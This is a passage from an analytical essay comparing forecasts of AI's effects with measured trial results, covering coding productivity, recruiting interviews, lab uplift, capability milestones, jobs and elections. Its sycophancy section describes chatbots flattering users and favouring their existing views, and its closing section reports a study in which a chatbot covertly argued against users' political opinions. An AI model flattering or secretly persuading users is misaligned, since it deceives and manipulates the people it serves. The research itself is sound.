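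The direction of an effect may also depend on the user's experience. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, possibly because senior lawyers can see what is good about a draft, while junior lawyers can only copy it. In another study they cite, software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a test afterwards.

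When Contractor and Reyes asked students how AI affects learning, most described one way it helps and one way it harms, and said that the result depends on how people use it. Students who had used AI in the experiment estimated its average effect quite accurately, while students who had not used it overestimated the benefit. The two groups had much the same theory, so the second group probably lacked experience of how the two effects balance.

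### Which facts settle the direction

Some of the missing facts are available before release. Economists can estimate the elasticity of demand for translation from how customers responded to earlier price changes. But a rough estimate may not be enough. If the estimate is 1.1 with a standard error of 0.3, there is only a 63% chance that the true figure is above 1.

A developer can also test whether a tutor that gives hints protects exam results better than one that gives answers, as long as students take the exam without the tutor. For a companion chatbot, a trial could estimate c and h by randomly assigning people to the chatbot, a human partner or neither, and following them for months instead of a day.

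Sometimes one channel can have so little effect that nobody needs to measure it precisely. A housebound person who sees nobody from week to week has almost no human contact to lose, so s is close to zero and a chatbot helps if it offers any lasting comfort. Similarly, an AI interpreter can't take work from anyone at a clinic that has never been able to afford an interpreter. This argument works for a known group of users but is much weaker for an app on general sale.

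Other facts depend on choices that people haven't made yet. Before a chatbot is available, nobody can observe how much of its use will replace time with friends, or whether those friends will be using chatbots too. Surveys about how people spend their evenings can narrow the range of likely answers, and early users' diaries can narrow it further. But early users are often unusual, and the internet studies suggest that the answer can change as more people join and habits settle.

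The same goes for how many students will delegate their work. Suppose that using AI as a tutor raises exam scores by 0.3 SD and delegating to it lowers them by 0.2 SD. Access then raises the average score as long as fewer than 60% of students delegate. A trial before release could estimate both effects by assigning students to use AI in one way or the other. But the share who delegate will depend on deadlines, what teachers check and how easy the next model makes it to hand over a whole assignment. That share could pass 60%, and access would then lower the average score, even if neither effect changed.

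## When AI's effects were forecast and then measured, how close were the forecasts?

At least six trials of AI systems since 2025 have included forecasts of their results, so we can check how well people judge the balance between an AI tool's good and bad effects. The forecasters, who included economists, recruiters, virologists and members of the public, often got the direction of the effect wrong, sometimes expecting too much of AI and sometimes too little.

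### Programmers who expected to save time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known case. It comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided by simulated coin flip whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

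On average, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 34 economists who were also asked predicted a cut of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. They had read a detailed description of the study and could earn up to $50 or $100 for an accurate answer.

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the trial only just shows that AI slowed these developers down. The evidence that the forecasts were wrong is much stronger, because a 24% cut in completion time is about five standard errors from the result.

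The developers had a good idea of which tasks would take long. The correlation between the time they predicted for a task and the time it took was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they were poor at predicting how AI would change those times. A good record of predicting an outcome is therefore weak evidence that someone can predict an AI tool's effect on it.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers already knew their projects well, so AI had less to add. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and AI tools handled them unreliably. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. Afterward, they still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

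Programmers sometimes underrate AI. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, describes a trial in which programmers built the same simple web server with or without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster, but estimated afterwards that it had made them only about 35% more productive. These estimates were not forecasts, and the task was far simpler than maintaining a large project.

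### The same experiment with newer tools

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' times by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. The estimate for the new developers was a 4% cut (interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase), and both intervals include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged people from taking part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard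 to measure how long each task took.

The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helps most. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI cuts the time by 40% for a third of them and by 10% for the rest. The average saving is 20%. If the developer keeps the first group out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10%. METR therefore thinks the true savings are probably larger than its estimates, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. But it considers the data very weak evidence of how much more.

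An effect measured with one model may not hold for later ones. The slowdown was a reasonable conclusion about the tools of early 2025, but within a year it probably no longer applied to similar work. Someone who uses trials of an older model to assess a new one is still forecasting, because they have to guess how much of the old effect will carry over. The economists' forecast of a 39% cut looks better now than it did in July 2025, although it is still just outside the interval for the returning developers.

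The second experiment also shows that a tool's effects can become harder to measure once the tool is popular. A randomised trial needs some people to go without the tool, and fewer will agree to that once they depend on it. Those who refuse are likely to be the people it affects most, so paying more volunteers who are willing to go without it will not solve the problem.

### A minute saved on a simple task

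The public makes a similar mistake to experienced programmers, but about much simpler work. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people, using 24 short tasks such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. In one study, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned others to do the tasks alone or with the chatbot.

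People expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, a saving small enough to be due to chance. Each task had an easier and a harder version. On the easier versions, the chatbot slowed people down by about ten seconds, though they had expected it to save time there too.

Almost all of the error was in predicting how long the task would take with the chatbot. Participants predicted 99 seconds without help, close to the actual 94, but they predicted 43 seconds with the chatbot and it took 86. Writing the prompts alone took 49 seconds on average, longer than they had expected the whole task to take. They were less optimistic about help from another person, which they expected to save only about 11 seconds.

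Using the chatbot did not correct the mistake. In the third study, people who had just done two tasks with it chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, while people who had worked alone chose it for 27.7%. Those who had used it were also more inclined to think it was faster. The METR developers also still believed that AI saved them time after weeks of work. But experience sometimes helps. In Contractor and Reyes's essay experiment, students who had used AI judged its effect on learning more accurately than those who hadn't.

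Companies that sell AI tools also make large claims about how much time they save. Microsoft advertised that DAX Copilot, which listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes, saved an average of five minutes per appointment. Lobentanzer describes a randomised trial with 238 doctors in which DAX had no clear effect on the time they spent on notes, while a rival product, Nabla, cut it by about 10%. In another study, documentation time fell from 5.3 minutes per patient to 4.5 with DAX. A five-minute saving would have eliminated nearly all of the original 5.3 minutes.

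That comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft, whose figure covers more than writing notes. Doctors in the randomised trial also used the tools in only about a third of their appointments. But an assessor has to predict both what a product does and how often people will use it. If a tool saves 90 seconds per use and doctors use it in a third of appointments, it saves an average of 30 seconds per appointment.

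### Novices in the laboratory

Overestimating what AI can do has different consequences when the concern is misuse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested, with 153 novices, whether access to AI helped with laboratory work relevant to biological risk. Of those with access to AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant.

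Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict both success rates (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecasts were 27% with AI and 12% without.

The superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts that 16% of novices would succeed with AI and 8% without it, while the virologists' medians were 40% and 30%. Most of the virologists' error was in predicting how well novices would do, whether or not they had AI. The difference between a group's two medians is a rough guide to how much it expected AI to help, and was ten percentage points for the virologists and eight for the superforecasters. The superforecasters were therefore much better at predicting how many novices would succeed, but only slightly better at predicting AI's effect. Both comparisons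 are uncertain because the groups were small.

We can't tell exactly how wrong the forecasts of AI's effect were, because only nine people completed the core tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The median forecasts imply a ratio of 2.25, which is inside that range. Forecasters clearly overestimated how often novices with AI would succeed, but AI could still have given those novices the relative advantage that forecasters expected.

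### Recruiters and game designers

People whose work AI could take over have made the opposite mistake. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 67,000 eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview and decided whom to hire.

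The firm asked 173 of its recruiters to predict the trial's results. On job offers, 36% expected applicants interviewed by AI to do worse, 49% expected no difference and 15% expected them to do better. On whether new staff would stay in the job, 48% expected worse results for those interviewed by AI, 39% expected no difference and 13% expected better results.

Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* reports that applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. More of them also started work and stayed, and they were no less productive. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, puts the increase in both job starts and one-month retention at 18%. These are relative increases from a low base. In the 2025 version, the share of applicants who received an offer rose from 8.7% to 9.7%.

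The retention forecasts were less wrong than they may seem. The 18% increase is among all applicants, and much of it comes from the extra offers. Among people who had accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to be in the job a month later, according to the 2025 version. A recruiter who expected no difference among people already hired missed a fairly small gain.

The forecasts of job offers are harder to excuse. The firm surveyed the recruiters after the trial had ended, and 98 of the 173 had assessed applicants in it. Recruiters made the offers themselves, and most of those in the trial offered jobs to a larger share of the applicants interviewed by AI than of those they had interviewed in person or by phone. Many seem not to have noticed this difference.

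They may have noticed the AI's failures instead. The voice agent had technical problems in 7% of interviews, and 5% of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI. Its strengths were harder to notice. For example, 42% of its interviews covered the required topics thoroughly, compared with 39% of human recruiters' interviews, a difference too small to notice without counting.

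Game designers were also too pessimistic about AI. In *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), participants improved simple computer games, such as a basic Tetris, by sending instructions to an AI coding agent. They could play each version and send further instructions twice. An AI also designed games by itself, but it could send only one message and never tested the result.

Amateur designers expected players to value the AI's games at 9 cents less than their own. Professionals, who included graphic designers and people from the games industry, expected a gap of 17 cents. Players were actually willing to pay 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. They rated the professionals' games above the amateurs' but still valued them 0.16 standard deviations less than the AI's, so the professionals were also wrong about which games players would value more.

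Designers' forecasts depend partly on how they rate their own games, so a designer who overrates them will expect to beat the AI even if they judge the AI's games perfectly. But designers changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea for a game, before they had played it or seen what anyone would pay for it. Reading the AI's idea improved these designers' forecasts, while using a chatbot made Yu and colleagues' participants more mistaken. This may be because it is easier to recognise a good idea when you read it than to notice that a chatbot has slowed you down by ten seconds.

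### Flattery that didn't polarise

Experts have also expected harm where a trial found a benefit. AI models tend to flatter users and favour arguments for what users already think, which is known as sycophancy. Many researchers worry that this will push people towards more extreme choices. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with about 1,500 Americans and 30 kinds of decision, such as how much money to share with a stranger or invest in the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either discussed the decision with a chatbot for about three minutes or went straight to their final choice.

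The chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's first inclination. Yet it moved people away from that inclination. The gap between the choices of people who first leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations.

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers, from fields including economics, psychology and computer science, to predict the effect. About 82% expected the gap to widen, and this share was similar for senior and junior researchers and across fields. On the measure that best matched the survey question, the gap shrank by 0.13 SD, and only 10% of the researchers had expected it to shrink by that much or more.

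About 85% of these experts correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, and sycophancy did push people's choices apart, as the experts feared. When the researchers told the chatbot to support users more strongly, it no longer brought people's choices closer together. But the chatbot also gave people useful information, and it made them more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Most experts underestimated how much this would counteract sycophancy. Only six of the 249 experts predicted both that sycophancy would drive choices apart and that the chatbot would bring them together overall.

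The survey may have encouraged this mistake. It defined sycophancy and then asked for predictions assuming the chatbot was sycophantic, which drew attention to only one of the two channels. Regulators could easily do the same if they ask experts about a named risk instead of the total effect. The trial also tested only three minutes of advice on a small decision, so its results may be a poor guide to the effects of months of agreement on someone's politics or marriage.

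### Too hopeful or too gloomy?

This table compares the forecasts with the results. A miss of sign means the typical forecaster got the direction wrong or expected no change where there was a rise.

| What people forecast | Forecasters | Forecast | Result | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of early-2025 AI on programming time | 16 developers | 24% less | 19% more | Sign, too hopeful |
| The same | 34 economists | 39% less | 19% more | Sign, too hopeful |
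| The same | 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 19% more | Sign, too hopeful |
| Time saved on short tasks | Members of the public | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds | Size, too hopeful |
| Time saved on the easier versions | Members of the public | Some saving | 10 seconds lost | Sign, too hopeful |
| Novices completing laboratory tasks | 77 superforecasters and experts | 27% with AI, 12% without | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | Size, with the sign unclear; overrated AI |
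| Job offers after AI interviews | 173 recruiters | 15% expected a rise | 12% rise | Sign, too gloomy |
| Retention after AI interviews | 173 recruiters | 13% expected a rise | 18% rise | Sign, too gloomy |
| Value of AI's games compared with one's own | Amateur designers | 0.3 SD lower | 0.3 SD higher | Sign, underrated AI |
| The same | Professional designers | 0.5 SD lower | 0.16 SD higher | Sign, underrated AI |
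| Effect of AI advice on the gap between people's choices | 249 researchers | 82% expected it to widen | 0.13 SD narrower | Sign, too gloomy |

People overestimated AI as an assistant, whether for programming, simple tasks or laboratory work, but underestimated it when it did a whole piece of work that they normally did themselves, such as conducting an interview or designing a game. Better models can't fully explain the difference, because the interview trial and METR's first experiment both took place in the first half of 2025. But six trials are too few to establish a pattern, and the sycophancy study fits it only partly.

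Economists were too optimistic about AI coding tools, but most of those in the sycophancy survey were too pessimistic, expecting harm that didn't occur. In both cases, they seem to have given too much weight to the most obvious way AI could have an effect. An AI writing code quickly is easier to imagine than the time spent checking that code, and flattery is easier to imagine than a useful fact that changes someone's mind. The economists who focused on temptation in the wallet study made a similar mistake.

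Direct experience of the work did not reliably make forecasts more accurate. The METR developers were less over-optimistic than the outside experts, but recruiters and game designers misjudged AI in the jobs they knew best. The recruiters and designers also had the most to lose if AI did well, so we can't tell whether their errors came from self-interest, pride or something else. Forecasts of the same trials from people with no stake in the result would help separate these explanations.

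In every trial with a numerical forecast, predicting no effect would have been more accurate than the typical forecast. This is always true when the forecast has the wrong sign. Shrinking forecasts toward zero helps with the overestimates that DellaVigna and Vivalt found in ordinary experiments, but it doesn't correct the sign. For example, halving the developers' forecast of a 24% time saving still gives a 12% saving.

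A forecast of the average effect can also hide opposite effects on different users. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a trial in which an AI business adviser improved the performance of already successful Kenyan entrepreneurs by just over 15%, while less successful ones did about 8% worse. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose and how they put it into practice, so no one could have predicted this result from the quality of the AI's answers alone.

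We shouldn't treat the share of sign errors in the table as an estimate of how often people get the direction of AI's effects wrong, because surprising results attract more attention. The abstracts of the programming, game design, sycophancy and 2025 interview papers all mention that people failed to predict the result. Researchers whose forecasters were right have less reason to advertise it. If forecasters got the sign right in 80 of 100 trials, and we heard about the forecasts in 10% of those trials but in 60% of the other 20, we would hear of eight successes and twelve failures, and might conclude that forecasters are usually wrong. A fairer count would start with every AI trial for which researchers had registered a forecasting survey.

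## How accurate have forecasts of AI's effects on whole societies been?

Forecasting AI's effect on a whole society requires multiplying estimates of at least four quantities: what AI can do, how much people use it, what each use changes, and how much of that change remains after firms and institutions respond. Even a good trial measures only what each use changes.

Suppose a finance ministry wants to know how much AI will raise national output over five years. Its analysts guess that AI will be able to help with 40% of work tasks, that workers will use it for 25% of those, that it will cut the time spent on the tasks they use it for by 30%, and that half of the saved time will turn into extra output. Multiplying the four numbers gives a forecast of a 1.5% rise in output. The table compares that forecast with two invented outcomes.

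| | AI can help | Workers use it | Time saved | Share turned into output | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 40% | 25% | 30% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Outcome where errors cancel | 80% | 12.5% | 30% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Outcome where errors compound | 32% | 20% | 24% | 40% | 0.6% |

In the first outcome, the ministry's forecast looks very accurate, even though it was wrong by a factor of two about both AI's abilities and their use. In the second, each of the four guesses was only 25% too high, but the errors multiply, so the forecast is about 2.4 times the true effect (1.25⁴).

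If each of the four guesses is typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and the errors are independent, their product is typically off by a factor of about 2.25 (1.5 to the power √4). If all four are off by that much in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of about five.

Only the last two of the four quantities can be negative. Early-2025 coding tools slowed down the programmers METR studied, and wider use of such a tool would have increased the loss. So someone who perfectly predicted a model's abilities and popularity still couldn't tell whether it would help, just as knowing the size of the productivity gain wasn't enough to tell whether translators would gain or lose jobs.

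In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that firms would find it profitable to use for 23% of those within ten years, and that it would cut costs by about 14% where they used it. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues contrast Acemoglu's resulting forecast for GDP, a total gain of 0.9% to 1.6%, with a suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could enable growth of 10% to 20% a year. Ten years of 10% growth would raise output by about 160%, and ordinary growth would account for only a small part of that.

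Wan and colleagues also estimated how far people's use of AI models lags behind what the models can do. They simulated workers doing their tasks with a chatbot, and concluded that current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of American occupations. But for 79% of the tasks where they predicted large savings, people made little use of Claude, Anthropic's model. The main obstacles, apart from things a chatbot can't do, were privacy rules and companies' closed computer systems. The true gap could be smaller, because simulated workers may be more patient than real ones and people may be using other companies' models for those tasks.

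AI researchers expect a long lag between machines being able to do all human work and actually doing it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2023 survey gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years later. The survey a year earlier put full automation at 2164, so neither estimate of that date deserves much trust. Sarma and colleagues add that too few forecasts in the field have resolved to check anyone's calibration. Most of those that have resolved are about what AI can do.

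### What AI can do

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The organisers later scored the 38 of the 172 questions that had known answers, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four were about tests of AI: competition maths problems (MATH), exam questions on many subjects (MMLU), questions about long texts (QuALITY), and the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

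| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast progress would be, and the superforecasters were further off. One mistaken belief about how fast language models would improve could have caused all four errors, so they are not four separate pieces of evidence.

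The forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, such as machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The specialists' median forecast for 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes captured and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individuals in neither group beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend. People who did well on these questions did not tend toward any particular view of the long-term risks, so a regulator can't use short-run scores to choose between optimists and pessimists about 2100.

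The same organisation now runs a larger exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Between August and September 2025, it asked them for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous maths problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one of them in 25 years. Experts put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures.

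It happened within about a year, when OpenAI released a proof on 8 September 2026 that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down (OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026)). According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof, and a computer checked it in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify.

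Superforecasters on the panel then gave a 10% chance that another of the problems would be solved by the end of the year. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof was 17 million lines long and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

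Events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, so neither result proves that the forecast was unreasonable. Some panellists had also given low figures because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which those panellists thought made 2027 nearly impossible whatever AI could do.

Optimists cited a January 2025 claim by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, perhaps within a year and a half. A rival solved it after about twenty months. Pessimists replied that olympiad questions take an afternoon and use known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. This was a sensible argument, and several experts concluded from it that AI would need a new architecture or a kind of creativity it lacked. In June 2025, the president of the institute that awards the prizes also said that AI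 was very far from contributing anything serious.

Other forecasts missed in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of predictions, including some made as a member of LEAP:

- In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open maths problem.
- Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers. It had reached 94% by September.
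- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. They passed $100 billion by July.

A sceptic might have chosen different forecasts to score than Todd did, but the panel's own updates agree with Todd's results. In April and May 2026, its experts forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a skilled person. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured one new model at 3.1 hours (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)).

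Todd finds that the heads of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly so. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Their knowledge of unreleased models may explain much of their advantage.

### A percentage of what?

LEAP's most quoted forecast, about AI progress as a whole, is much harder to interpret. In the panel's first report, the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI would outcompete any human software engineer and finish years of research in days or weeks.

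But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, in 2030, pick "rapid" as the best description of what had happened. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal shows that this is different from asking for that chance, and credits Yarrow Bouchard with noticing the problem.

Nobody can recover a forecaster's belief about rapid progress from the number she submits. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. If the survey scores squared error, her best answer is her average expectation, 26% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%). If it scores absolute error, her best answer is 10%. If she misreads the question, as at least one superforecaster admitted doing, she will answer 20%.

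The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording but said that its main findings did not depend on this question, which was one of 18. It also had a good reason for asking about the panel, because votes can be counted, while people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. titotal accepts this and suggests asking both questions.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objects that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher, so respondents had no way to predict less. The maths results of 2026 make this objection look weaker for abstract reasoning, but they provide little evidence about household robots.

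Neither complaint affects the questions about maths or revenue, where the outcome is easy to check, but both matter more for social effects, where somebody has to decide how to judge the outcome. In spring 2026, LEAP asked whether AI would make Americans better or worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. About 68% of experts and 67% of the public said worse, compared with 51% of superforecasters. On making difficult decisions, 58% of experts expected people to get better, while the public was split, with 37% expecting people to get better and 39% expecting them to get worse. These groups disagree about the direction of the effect, and it may not be possible to tell who was right even in 2046, when the forecast period ends.

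### Jobs that were supposed to disappear

Predictions about work go back further, so some of their deadlines have passed. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. The longer deadline passed in late 2026.

Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed as career advice. Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that radiologists' average pay had risen by almost half since 2015. Hinton was much more accurate about what AI would be able to do. Regulators had approved hundreds of AI systems for reading scans, and some matched or beat doctors on standard tests.

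The forecast went wrong in its later steps. Many of the systems look for a single condition and do worse at hospitals that didn't supply their training data. Radiologists also spent only 36% of their time reading scans in one study that Mousa cites. And when scans become quicker to read, doctors can order more of them. Hinton later told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing, but not the direction.

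In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations that computers could potentially take over in "perhaps a decade or two". This is often remembered as a prediction that 47% of American jobs would vanish, but they forecast what computers would be able to do and declined to predict how many jobs would go. The forecast's window runs from about 2023 to 2033, so it hasn't failed yet.

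We can already check Frey and Osborne's predictions about which occupations were safest from automation. With the help of AI researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. The model gave accountants a 94% probability, and writers and applications developers about 4% each. Writing and programming are now among the most common uses of AI. Frey and Osborne had treated creativity as one of the main obstacles to automation, a common view in 2013 that turned out to be a poor guide to what language models can do.

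American unemployment was about 7% in late 2013. In November 2026 it was 4.0%, although payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, according to HRD America. That rules out mass unemployment so far, but national figures can't show how AI affected unemployment.

Studies of individual workers are more informative, but their results conflict. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to the workers' official records. They ruled out average effects of more than 1% on earnings or hours. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found in American payroll data that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady.

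Both could be right, because if firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners instead of sacking people, a study of existing workers will find almost no effect. But technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, which could have hurt beginners even without AI. LEAP's experts expect people with little experience to remain a small share of new hires at the largest technology companies, close to the current level, and some name AI as a cause (Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*).

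The table separates predictions that have failed from those still open.

| Prediction | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton (2016): AI will read scans better, so stop training radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Failed on jobs, partly right on capability |
| Frey and Osborne (2013): 47% of workers in jobs computers could take over | About 2023 to 2033 | Open, and not a forecast of job losses |
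| Amodei (May 2025): unemployment could reach 10–20% in one to five years | 2026 to 2030 | Open, with unemployment at 4.0% |
| LEAP experts (2025): white-collar employment grows by 2%, against a trend of 6.8% | 2030 | Open |
| LEAP experts (2025): AI assists with 18% of American working hours | 2030 | Open |

Amodei's forecast is hard to test because it covers a range of dates. Unemployment of 4.0% is evidence against the early end of the range, but nobody can show that the forecast is wrong until 2030. Even then, people could disagree about whether it failed, because Amodei said only what "could" happen.

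### The elections that deepfakes were going to swing

In January 2024, with elections due in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which about 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The Forum warned that AI would make both worse. Few people who gave such warnings estimated how many votes AI would change, so nobody can score the warnings properly, but researchers did count AI-generated fakes after the elections.

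Sam Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found just 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections. They also found no evidence that AI had measurably changed the result of the American election. Meta, which owns Facebook, said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. Meta has an interest in that conclusion, and fact-checkers see only a fraction of what people post.

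Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reviewed 78 election deepfakes collected by the magazine *Wired*. Half were not meant to deceive anyone, such as translations of a candidate's own speeches. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI, by editing a video or hiring an impersonator. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that the demand for misinformation matters more than the supply.

Others think this misses much of the harm. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a group of researchers, looked at 50 countries that held competitive elections in 2024 and found AI incidents in 80% of them. It judged AI's role harmful in 69% of the 215 incidents. Stockwell's team also described fake pornography of politicians, and voters who could no longer tell whether genuine recordings were real. If a candidate quits after being targeted with fake pornography, she and her supporters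 are harmed, but that harm won't show up in a count of viral fakes or a study of changed votes.

The sceptics have the better case on whether AI fakes decided elections, but the evidence is too thin to favour either side on whether AI damaged politics in other ways. Incident counts show how often people used AI, but not what would have happened without it.

Older evidence gave forecasters reason to be less alarmed about AI's effect on votes. Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that canvassing, calls and adverts in general elections persuaded almost nobody on average. Using AI to make such messages cheaper should therefore change few votes.

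### One argument, or eight weeks of hints

Conversation may be different. Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Someone who read only this study might expect chatbots to transform politics.

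Five months later, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla published *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot secretly argued against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

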